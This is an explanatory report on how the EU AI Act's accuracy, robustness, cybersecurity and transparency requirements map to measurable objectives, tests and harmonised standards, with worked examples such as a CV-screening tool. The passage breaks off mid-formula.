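# How the EU AI Act's requirements for transparency, robustness and security map to measurable objectives and technical tests

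## What does the AI Act require, of whom and from when?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, with the last major one in August 2028. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that develop AI for uses where an error can injure people or deprive them of a job or a loan. These systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep to it for their whole life, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

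It is hard to test whether a system's robustness is "appropriate". An engineer can measure the robustness of an image classifier as its average accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures, its accuracy under the worst disturbance in a test set, or the largest change to a picture that provably cannot alter the classifier's answer. These measures cannot be converted into one another, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another. The Act does not specify which measure to use or what score is sufficient. Article 15(2) only obliges the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) noted that earlier work on the Act had paid little attention to robustness and cybersecurity, and they identified legal shortcomings in the provisions.

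### Who and what the Act covers

The duties depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure duties. All other systems are free of obligations. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give an estimate, made while the proposal was being prepared, that these would make up 85% of AI systems.

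A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit, across eight areas. A provider can take a listed system out of the class if it poses no significant risk, but has to document that assessment. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment. Section B of Annex I covers cars, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery. The technical requirements apply to manufacturers of these products only through the sector's own legislation.

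The two most important roles are the provider, which is responsible for nearly all the testing, and the deployer. According to definitions collected by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

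A bank that substantially modifies the scoring system, or sells it under its own brand, becomes its provider. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then give the bank sufficient technical documentation and technical access for testing, and disclose known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

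The Act also distinguishes between a system and a model. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. According to the European Commission, it becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. Articles 8 to 15 apply to systems, while most published machine-learning tests measure models, so an excellent benchmark score for a model is only partial evidence about the product around it. A system with a mediocre model can still be acceptable if a backup takes over when the model fails, and Article 15 expressly allows such redundancy. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are an exception because they have their own chapter, with duties that apply to the model directly.

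### The clauses that call for evidence

Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces Articles 8 to 15 from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Article 8 ties every requirement to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The requirements can therefore become stricter as methods improve, without a change in the law.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the product. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce these risks through design where technically feasible, and address the rest through controls, information and training. The article requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. For most Annex III systems this will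 be the provider, at least until an authority reviews the judgement.

Article 9(8) is the provision closest to engineering practice. It requires providers to test a system before they market it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. A probabilistic threshold is a pass mark expressed as a probability. For an exam-scoring system, it might be agreement with a panel of teachers on at least 95% of scripts, with a stated confidence that the true rate is no lower. Defining the metric in advance matters because a provider who picks it after seeing the results can nearly always find a flattering one. The Act therefore requires a metric and a threshold but lets the provider choose both.

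Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and Annex IV specifies its contents. These include the testing procedures, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, dated and signed test reports, and an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate for the particular system. Article 15 does not itself require that explanation.

Article 13 requires the system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that a deployer can expect, along with circumstances that could affect them. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This looks like a duty to describe such an ability where one exists, and it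 is not obvious that a system without one would breach it. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

Article 15 also requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4 covers accidental errors and faults, and paragraph 5 covers attacks by unauthorised third parties.

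Articles 50, 53 and 55 also matter outside this core. Article 50 requires providers to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system and to make AI-generated content detectable as such. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to inform the companies that build on the model. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the two annexes with the details. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

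The fourth is an individual's right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, if a decision based on an Annex III system significantly and adversely affects someone, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must provide the explanation, but often cannot inspect the model's internals and has to rely on what the provider supplied under Article 13.

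### Five properties to measure

Article 3, which lists the Act's definitions, does not define robustness or explainability, so working definitions have to come from the Act's other clauses and from engineering usage. A CV-sorting tool can illustrate most of these definitions.

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a model's output in a form the audience can use. A recruiter who learns that a hiring tool marked an applicant down for a two-year gap in employment has an explanation, provided the gap did lower the score. Reliability means consistently correct performance under the conditions of intended use, together with trustworthy confidence estimates. If the tool gives each of a hundred applicants an 80% chance of being suitable, about eighty should be. The Act has no separate reliability requirement, but Article 15 covers reliability through accuracy and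 consistent performance.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing despite unintended errors, faults, noise or changes in conditions. For example, a CV-screening tool should give a slightly crooked scan the same score as a straight one. Security is resistance to deliberate attempts to change the system's outputs or extract confidential information from it. An applicant attacks the tool by pasting the job advertisement into a CV in white text, which the recruiter cannot see but the model can read. The same misreading of a document can therefore be a robustness or a security failure, depending on whether someone caused it deliberately.

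Safety means keeping the risk of harm to people at an acceptable level. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For example, programming a surgical robot to halt its arm when the camera image fails makes the robot safer, even though its vision model is no more accurate. The Act addresses safety mainly in Article 9, while explainability draws on Articles 13, 14 and 86.

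### Standards and conformity assessment

The vagueness of Article 15 is partly deliberate. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, according to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests these European standards, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC lead the drafting for the AI Act, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Commission then reviews each finished standard against the Act. If it finds that the standard reflects the law accurately, it puts the reference forward for publication in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

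That publication creates a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*), a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so a cybersecurity standard gives no presumption about accuracy. An authority that disagrees has to show why. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that proves compliance another way does so without the presumption. If suitable standards do not appear, the Commission can under certain conditions adopt "common specifications", which have the same effect.

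Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the routes for Annex III:

- For biometric systems, a provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal control, in which it checks its own system, and assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. If no standards or specifications exist, or the provider has not fully applied them, the notified body is compulsory.
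- For the other seven areas, including employment, education and credit, internal control is the only route. No outsider checks the system before sale.

Products under Section A of Annex I follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's technical requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment whichever procedure was used, but changes to a continuously learning system do not if the provider planned and documented them at the outset.

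The missing standards therefore affect companies differently. Without them, a biometrics company must pay a notified body to assess its system. A company that sells CV-sorting software assesses its own system with or without standards, but without them it also chooses the metric, the test and the threshold. Some companies can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk system covered by both laws counts as meeting that part if it fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, to the extent that the declaration of conformity covers them.

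### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It was adopted on 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
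|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties (Article 50) |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III |
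| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex I |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the amendment postponed only the first three sections of the high-risk chapter and Article 86 is not in them. But the article refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027, so it probably has little practical force before then.

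The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 8, 9, 13, 14 and 15, but it narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI that serves only convenience or performance optimisation counts only if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that let manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the law covering their product, and allows it to limit particular AI Act duties where a product law in Section A already gives equivalent protection.

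In its proposal of November 2025, the European Commission justified the delay by citing delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies, and a lack of harmonised standards. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presented the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty, and reported 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Digital-rights groups had opposed the package since the proposal, objecting that people affected by these systems would wait longer for protections already in law.

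The supporters have a point about Article 15, since a provider without a standard has to guess what an authority will accept. Their argument is weaker for Article 9(8), which already requires providers to define their own metrics and thresholds. The new dates are also fixed, so the obligations will start even if the standards are delayed again.

The postponement also gave providers sixteen more months to bring Annex III systems to market under an exemption. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, a provider that lawfully sells a single unit before that date can go on selling the same type and model without further certification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for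 systems intended for private employers and lenders.

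## How is a legal requirement turned into a measurable objective?

Providers of high-risk systems have to choose their own metrics and thresholds, so they first have to turn the legal text into something an engineer can measure. This problem affects regulated software in general. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review by Kosenkov and colleagues in which 96 of the 255 studies that reported a compliance challenge named the abstractness of regulations. Developers often cannot use an abstract rule as a software requirement until someone has translated it into concrete terms.

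### The chain from clause to evidence

The translation has seven steps. The provider starts with a legal clause and identifies a property from it, such as robustness. The provider then states an objective, which is something concrete the system must achieve, and picks a metric for it. An assessment method produces a value for the metric, a threshold separates a pass from a fail, and evidence lets someone else check the result.

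The duty in Article 15(4) to be resilient to errors is short enough to follow through all seven. *The European Artificial Intelligence Act* (Heidemann, Herd and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. Suppose a provider applies this duty to a CV-sorting tool that reads scanned applications, scores each from 0 to 100 and recommends an interview for scores of 70 or more. The table shows one team's decisions, with invented numbers, alongside equally defensible alternatives.

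| Step | The team's decision | A defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Legal clause | "Errors" include bad scans from applicants | They also include mistakes by recruiters who operate the tool |
| Property | Robustness, because nobody tilts a scan on purpose | Accuracy, because crooked scans are ordinary input |
| Objective | A tilt of up to 5 degrees does not change the recommendation | A tilt of up to 10 degrees barely changes the score |
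| Metric | Share of recommendations that change | Average change in score |
| Assessment method | Tilt 2,000 past CVs by a random angle and score them again | Try every whole degree on each CV and count the worst result |
| Threshold | At most 1% change in the sample | 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% |
| Evidence | Signed test report with data and code | Signed test report with summary figures |

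If the recommendation changes for 14 of the 2,000 CVs, the rate is 0.7% and the tool passes. It fails the stricter threshold on the same data, because the true rate could be about 1.1%. An average score change of half a point could look harmless, but an applicant whose score falls from 70.2 to 69.7 loses the interview.

These decisions need different kinds of expertise. Whether a crooked scan is an "error" is partly a legal question, while judging whether 5 degrees is realistic requires someone who has seen the applications. *MARLA* (2026), a proposal for how regulators and companies can learn from assessments, describes a common division of labour in which technical teams design tests based on their understanding of the system and legal teams review requirements based on their reading of the text. The two groups communicate worst where they need to combine their work.

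### Properties and responsibilities

An early way to build the chain started from software quality standards. Kelly, Zafar and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, an applied research institute in Munich, described it in *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024). They worked from the provisional agreement of December 2023, before the Act was final. As far as they knew, theirs was the first systematic method for deriving technical requirements from the Act for each company in a supply chain.

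Kelly and colleagues began with ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard that divides the quality of an AI system into attributes and sub-attributes. The standard had no safety attribute and neglected human oversight, ethical integrity and transparency for different audiences, so they added these, along with data-quality attributes from a related standard. They then assigned sub-attributes to each of Articles 9 to 15. The long list for Article 15 includes functional correctness, faultlessness, robustness, fault tolerance, integrity and resistance.

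The researchers based the assignments on their own experience, and at least one is debatable. Their table lists explainability under human oversight but not under transparency (Article 13), where it lists interpretability, defined as how far someone can analyse a system's inner workings to understand its behaviour. In their worked example, however, they use explainability, reasoning that it serves both requirements. A provider who followed the table would therefore test something different for Article 13 than one who followed the example.

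The more original part of the method concerns who does what. A car manufacturer may buy a component that recognises traffic signs from one company, which in turn uses a model from another. Kelly and colleagues connect these companies through design contracts, in which each party guarantees certain things provided that certain assumptions hold. The provider of the sign-recognition component, for instance, assumes that the component can express the main factors behind a prediction in a way people understand. That assumption becomes a technical requirement for somebody else:

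- The AI developer, who builds the model, must document its architecture and training. The developer must also supply general explanations of how the model recognises each class of sign, and explanations of individual outputs, for example with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed.
- The system integrator, who fits the component into the car, must supply the requirements for its interface with the rest of the vehicle.

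This is useful because the Act places the main responsibility on the provider, who may have no access to the model's training data or architecture. But the example doesn't include a metric. The developer's explanations must satisfy "the required level of explainability", which the contract doesn't specify. The provider's only guarantee is that appropriate documentation is available.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They do not claim to cover the whole Act, and their mapping does not measure how much of each article the attributes cover. They also write that fairness, transparency and adaptability lack precise metrics, which they consider a particular problem for contracts. They find it unclear what human oversight would mean for a fully autonomous vehicle.

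Heidemann and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, extended the method a few months later using goal structuring notation, a technique from safety engineering. An engineer writes the main claim at the top of a diagram and splits it into narrower claims until a piece of evidence can support each one. This makes unsupported claims easy to spot. The white paper applies the method to traceability for an automated parking system, fairness for a factory robot that must stop when a person comes near, and explainability for a brain-computer interface.

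The brain-computer interface example comes closest to a measurable objective. A classifier sorts brain images, and a separate module produces heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced its decision. The developer guarantees that the heatmaps identify the important regions "within the accepted range of pixel coverage rate". Pixel coverage rate is a metric, but the paper does not say what range is acceptable. The evidence it lists is the developer's own documentation of the module and its design. The contract also assumes that the classifier is accurate and robust on its training data. This is weak support for claims about new patients, because a model can perform well on data it has memorised.

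### From a risk to a target value

Another Fraunhofer institute, IAIS, starts from possible harm instead of the Act's articles. Its assessment catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), first appeared in German in 2021, when the Act was only a proposal. Its six dimensions are reliability, transparency, fairness, data protection, safety and security, and the division of control between people and the system. The assessor rates the potential damage in each dimension as low, medium or high and can skip any rated low. Reliability can never be rated low, because a system whose errors did not matter could be replaced by one that produced random outputs.

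For each remaining dimension, the assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives and turns them into criteria, with a target interval wherever a criterion can be quantified. The provider then documents measures for the data, the AI component, the surrounding software or the system's operation. Depending on the measure, the evidence is a document, a test report, a process description or a combination of these.

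For robustness, the provider lists the disturbances it expects, such as sensor noise or bad weather, and estimates how often and how strongly each will occur. It then sets an "application boundary", the level of disturbance up to which the AI component must still process its input correctly. Beyond that boundary, the system should detect and intercept the problem. The CV tool, for example, would score scans tilted by up to 5 degrees and ask the applicant for a new scan if the tilt were greater. The provider chooses and justifies a metric and a target interval for each disturbance, then tests the component first and the complete application second.

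The catalogue also warns that a model trained on images rotated by 90 degrees may still fail at 45, so a test that reuses the training disturbances can overstate the model's robustness. Four of the eight robustness measures call only for documentation. The other four also call for a process description and a test report, and two of those four concern monitoring during operation.

Poretschkin and colleagues deliberately set no general thresholds, because a value that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. They illustrate this with machine translation, where the common BLEU metric scores similarity to a human translation from 0 to 100. A German standardisation roadmap recommended a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. A system that misses a target does not automatically fail the assessment. The assessor records the gap and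 later weighs it against the other dimensions, because improving one can harm another, as when publishing more about a model helps attackers.

This comes closer to a test than the quality-model approach does, but fits the final Act imperfectly. The catalogue treats adversarial examples as a robustness issue, whereas the Act covers them under cybersecurity in Article 15(5). A provider who reuses a robustness report from the catalogue therefore has to re-sort the results by paragraph of Article 15. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) called the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI its authors knew, but also cumbersome, because a developer checking all the measures for data has to consult all six dimensions.

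### Controls and tests

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., December 2025) is a more recent and more detailed mapping from research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden. It divides the Act's obligations into 11 groups, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. Seven of the groups come from the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, and the other four cover management and paperwork duties. The paper traces the activities to published sources, mostly ISO standards, data protection law, an auditors' manual and research papers.

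Each activity is either a control, which checks that a procedure, document or safeguard is in place, or a test, which examines how the system behaves under specified conditions. Buscemi and colleagues also label each activity with one or more targets: the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. The following figures come from counting the entries in their tables.

| Requirement group | Sub-requirements | Tests | Controls |
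|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Privacy and data governance | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Transparency | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Accountability | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Risk management | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Technical documentation | 5 | 1 | 4 |
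| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 13 | 53 |

Robustness is the only group with more tests than controls. Its five tests are stress testing, drift detection, deliberate fault injection, red teaming (attacks by a friendly team) and calibration. Its two controls check for backup components and for a way to hand over to a human. The transparency group has two tests, both concerning explanation methods, and six controls. Two of those controls check documents about the model and its data, and the other four check what the system's users are told.

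Even for stress testing, fault injection and red teaming, the assessor only has to establish whether someone carried out the test. A system could satisfy the red-teaming entry even if the red team broke it on every attempt. Only the calibration test, which compares a model's confidence scores with its actual performance, examines the model itself. None of the 66 activities has a numerical pass mark.

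Controls have the same limitation in a stronger form. If an assessor confirms that the CV tool can pass doubtful cases to a recruiter, this shows that the mechanism exists, but not that the model recognises which cases are doubtful. However, controls can establish that someone is responsible for testing the next version of a model, whereas a test result applies only to the version tested. Buscemi and colleagues treat controls and tests as complementary, which seems right, but for Article 15 controls cannot make up for a missing test.

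The mapping was tried on a system under development at Scania, the Swedish vehicle manufacturer. The system monitors the network that connects a vehicle's electronic components and flags traffic that looks like a cyberattack. The engineers had evaluated early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with synthetic manipulations. A human verifies low-confidence detections, and the engineers use SHAP to see which traffic features contributed to an alert.

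However, much of the case consists of instructions. For example, engineers are to watch for changes in network traffic after firmware updates and provide a simpler rule-based fallback in case the model fails. The case does not mention fault injection. According to the calibration entry, the performance metrics include confidence intervals and engineers can adjust the thresholds for activating rules. Neither fact shows whether alerts with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Another entry calls for the detection rate, the delay under heavy traffic and the robustness to noise, but the paper reports no values.

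The legal basis is also uncertain. Buscemi and colleagues treat the system as high-risk and apply the articles directly, but vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, so the technical requirements would probably apply to Scania only through vehicle legislation. The case is useful as an example of how to organise evidence for a complicated product, but much less useful for judging whether Scania's system would pass.

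The difference between controls and tests also matters in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. According to *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), the EU project that coordinates the sandbox pilots distinguishes sandboxes that provide only legal and procedural oversight from those that add structured technical testing. The paper also mentions COMPL-AI, a suite of executable tests that links the Act to 27 benchmarks for language models.

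### Different objectives from the same clause

Two providers can share a mapping and still test different things. In the CV example, one team would pass the tool and another would fail it, using the same 2,000 applications and the same clause. Buscemi and colleagues explicitly allow other ways of breaking down a requirement, depending on sector and risk. *MARLA* warns that if every company builds its own mapping ad hoc, assessments will be hard to compare across companies, sectors and member states. An employer choosing between two CV tools might find a robustness figure of 99% in both sets of instructions and not realise that one is an average and the other a worst case.

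A provider makes choices when it turns a legal requirement into a measurable objective, whether or not it writes them down. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a paper on automated compliance checks, notes that a pass/fail check for "appropriate" robustness requires somebody to pick a number. If that number is hard to find in a script, an auditor is no better off than with a PDF. A written chain from requirement to test at least lets an outsider see where two teams chose differently and dispute that step.

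*A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models using Explainability Methods* (Bhaumik, Dey and Kayal, 2022) gives red, amber and green ranges for most of its metrics, some of them its own proposals. The paper applies these ranges to a model that predicts large insurance claims from a dataset of 1,338 people. The model scored green on both accuracy measures and red on checks of its statistical assumptions, including one for inputs that overlap too much, such as age and body mass index.

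The overlap check uses the variance inflation factor, and the framework gives a green rating only to values below 1. The factor equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of an input's variation that the other inputs account for. It is 1 when there is no overlap and higher otherwise, so no model can get a green rating. Readers who know the formula can find this mistake because Bhaumik and colleagues published the threshold. A red rating alone would not have revealed it.

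Publication made the mistake visible, but the Act does not require providers to publish their chains. Most of the reasoning stays in the technical documentation, so the choices behind a CV-sorting tool may go unchallenged until an authority requests that documentation.

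## Who sets the pass marks, and how far have the European standards got?

A harmonised standard could settle some of these choices for every provider, for instance by specifying how far to tilt a scanned CV in a test and how many recommendations may change. No such standard exists yet for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, so providers still set their own pass marks. The only standard that the European Commission has cited for the AI Act concerns the provider's internal management.

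### A request with two missed deadlines

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, reports that they missed both the first deadline, in April 2025, and the August deadline the Commission set when it updated the request in June.

The updated request covers the technical requirements for high-risk systems, the quality management system that a provider must run under Article 17, and the conformity assessment. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts. A draft normally goes from a working group to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national members then hold a formal vote before CEN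 and CENELEC ratify the text.

European Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but write none of the text. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found basic problems. A year later, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission listed the main ones as the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

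The Commission also considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI in an organisation, for Article 17. It rejected this because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a missed business opportunity, whereas the Act addresses harm to people.

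In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for information and final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the draft would skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for the whole set.

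Skipping the vote saves time, but it means JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. A consumer group could therefore rightly object that a test is weak and still see it in the first edition. The Commission's review before citation remains as a safeguard.

### One standard finished

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the Commission's decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. A week later the Parliament's research service described the rest of the requested standards as still under development.

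JTC 21 has produced other documents in the meantime. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, counts 18 published documents and 35 in progress as of July 2026. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competences of professional AI ethicists. The table lists the documents that matter most for high-risk systems, with the article each one mainly serves.

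| Standard | Subject | Article | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft |
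| EN 18229-4 (planned) | Accuracy | 15 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | 15 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Draft |

The standards for accuracy and robustness appear to be the furthest behind, although these are the properties that engineers know best how to measure. The Luxembourg list has no general standard for either, only a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, says work on accuracy began in August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. The experts may not be starting from nothing, because the two subjects split off from earlier work in the same series, but they are very unlikely to meet a target of the end of 2026.

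EN 18286 gives some idea of how long the remaining steps take. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC expected to open its public enquiry within weeks, and the Commission cited the standard in October 2026. The final stages took most of a year, even with the emergency measures. At the same pace, a standard on robustness would have to enter its enquiry around the start of 2027 for the Commission to cite it before the Annex III rules start on 2 December 2027. Providers would also want some time to read it and run the tests.

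The finished standard, EN 18286, gives limited help with testing. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for defining, running and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. Article 17 calls for such a system to include test procedures and a schedule for carrying them out. A company that sells CV-sorting software could follow EN 18286 and have an excellent procedure for testing the software on crooked scans, but it would still have to decide for itself whether a 1% change in recommendations is acceptable.

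Following EN 18286 does not exempt a biometrics company from hiring a notified body, because the standard does not cover the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers of those models to a code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity.

### Why the drafts contain procedures and few numbers

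Even a complete set of standards would probably leave many thresholds unspecified. The drafts mostly set out how a provider should choose and justify a threshold, and seldom contain one. This is partly because the same series has to cover CV-sorting tools, exam-scoring systems and medical devices, and a value that suits one would be wrong for another. The state of the art also advances, so a number that experts agree on in 2026 could be too low by the time the standard takes effect, and the record so far suggests that revising it would be slow.

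Standards bodies decide by consensus, which also favours requiring a written justification over setting a minimum score. A company whose product scores 0.88 has a strong reason to oppose a minimum of 0.90, but little reason to oppose having to explain in writing why it considers 0.88 sufficient. Public authorities and consumer groups can accept this compromise because a written justification at least gives them something to examine.

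For its final review, however, the Commission will use a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The Commission says a standard should be clear enough "to leave no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The requirements should also concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. The Commission cited EN 18286 even though it is about the company, because Article 17 itself requires the company to be organised in a certain way. Accuracy and robustness are properties of the product, so the same exception can't be justified for Parts 4 and 5.

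A standard that only required providers to choose an appropriate threshold would repeat the problem in Article 15 and should fail this review. A workable middle course would be for the standard to specify which disturbances to test, how many samples to use, how to calculate the uncertainty and which reasons to record. Two laboratories would then get roughly the same robustness figure for the same CV tool, even if they disagreed about whether the figure was good enough.

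### How much is enough?

One way to set a pass mark is to compare a system with the state of the art. The Act's phrase, "generally acknowledged state of the art", suggests established good practice rather than the best result in the latest research. Suppose that the CV tools on the market change between 0.5% and 3% of their recommendations when an applicant's scan is crooked. A provider at 0.7% would compare well, while one at 6% would need to explain why its tool does worse. The comparison is practical because it uses what others have achieved, but it fails when the whole market is poor. If every tool changed its recommendation for one applicant in ten because of a crooked scan, 10% would be the state of the art.

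The comparison also requires everyone to measure the same thing, which the benchmarks in Article 15(2) could help with. The Commission is to encourage their development in cooperation with organisations such as metrology institutes, but the paragraph sets no deadline and doesn't oblige anyone to use them. A ranking of tools also can't show whether the best one is good enough for the job.

British health and safety law starts from the harm instead. It requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and engineers describe the remaining risk as "as low as reasonably practicable". British courts have held since 1949 that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose that, because of bad scans, a CV tool wrongly rejects 40 out of every 10,000 suitable applicants. Asking people with unreadable scans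 to upload them again costs €5,000 a year and reduces the number to 10. Having a recruiter reread every rejected application costs €400,000 and reduces it to 8. Under the British test, the provider would have to ask for new scans but could probably refuse to have every rejected application reread.

This makes the provider look at consequences, which a comparison with rivals does not. It also lets the acceptable error rate fall as precautions become cheaper. But somebody has to weigh money against harm. In industrial safety, regulators have decades of accident statistics, and they combine the test with an upper limit on risk that no cost can justify exceeding. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets that limit for workers at roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. There is no comparable figure for losing an interview unfairly, or for most other effects on fundamental rights.

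The test also fits the Act imperfectly, because Article 9 requires providers to reduce risk through design as far as is "technically feasible" and doesn't mention cost. A provider who leaves out an affordable design change because it isn't worth the money may satisfy the British test and still breach Article 9. Only enforcement, or the finished standard on risk management, can clarify how cheap a measure has to be before an authority insists on it.

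The approach closest to Articles 9(8) and 15 is to let the provider declare a threshold and justify it. *Governance-as-Code*, the paper on automated compliance checks, turns this into a formula:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated loss)

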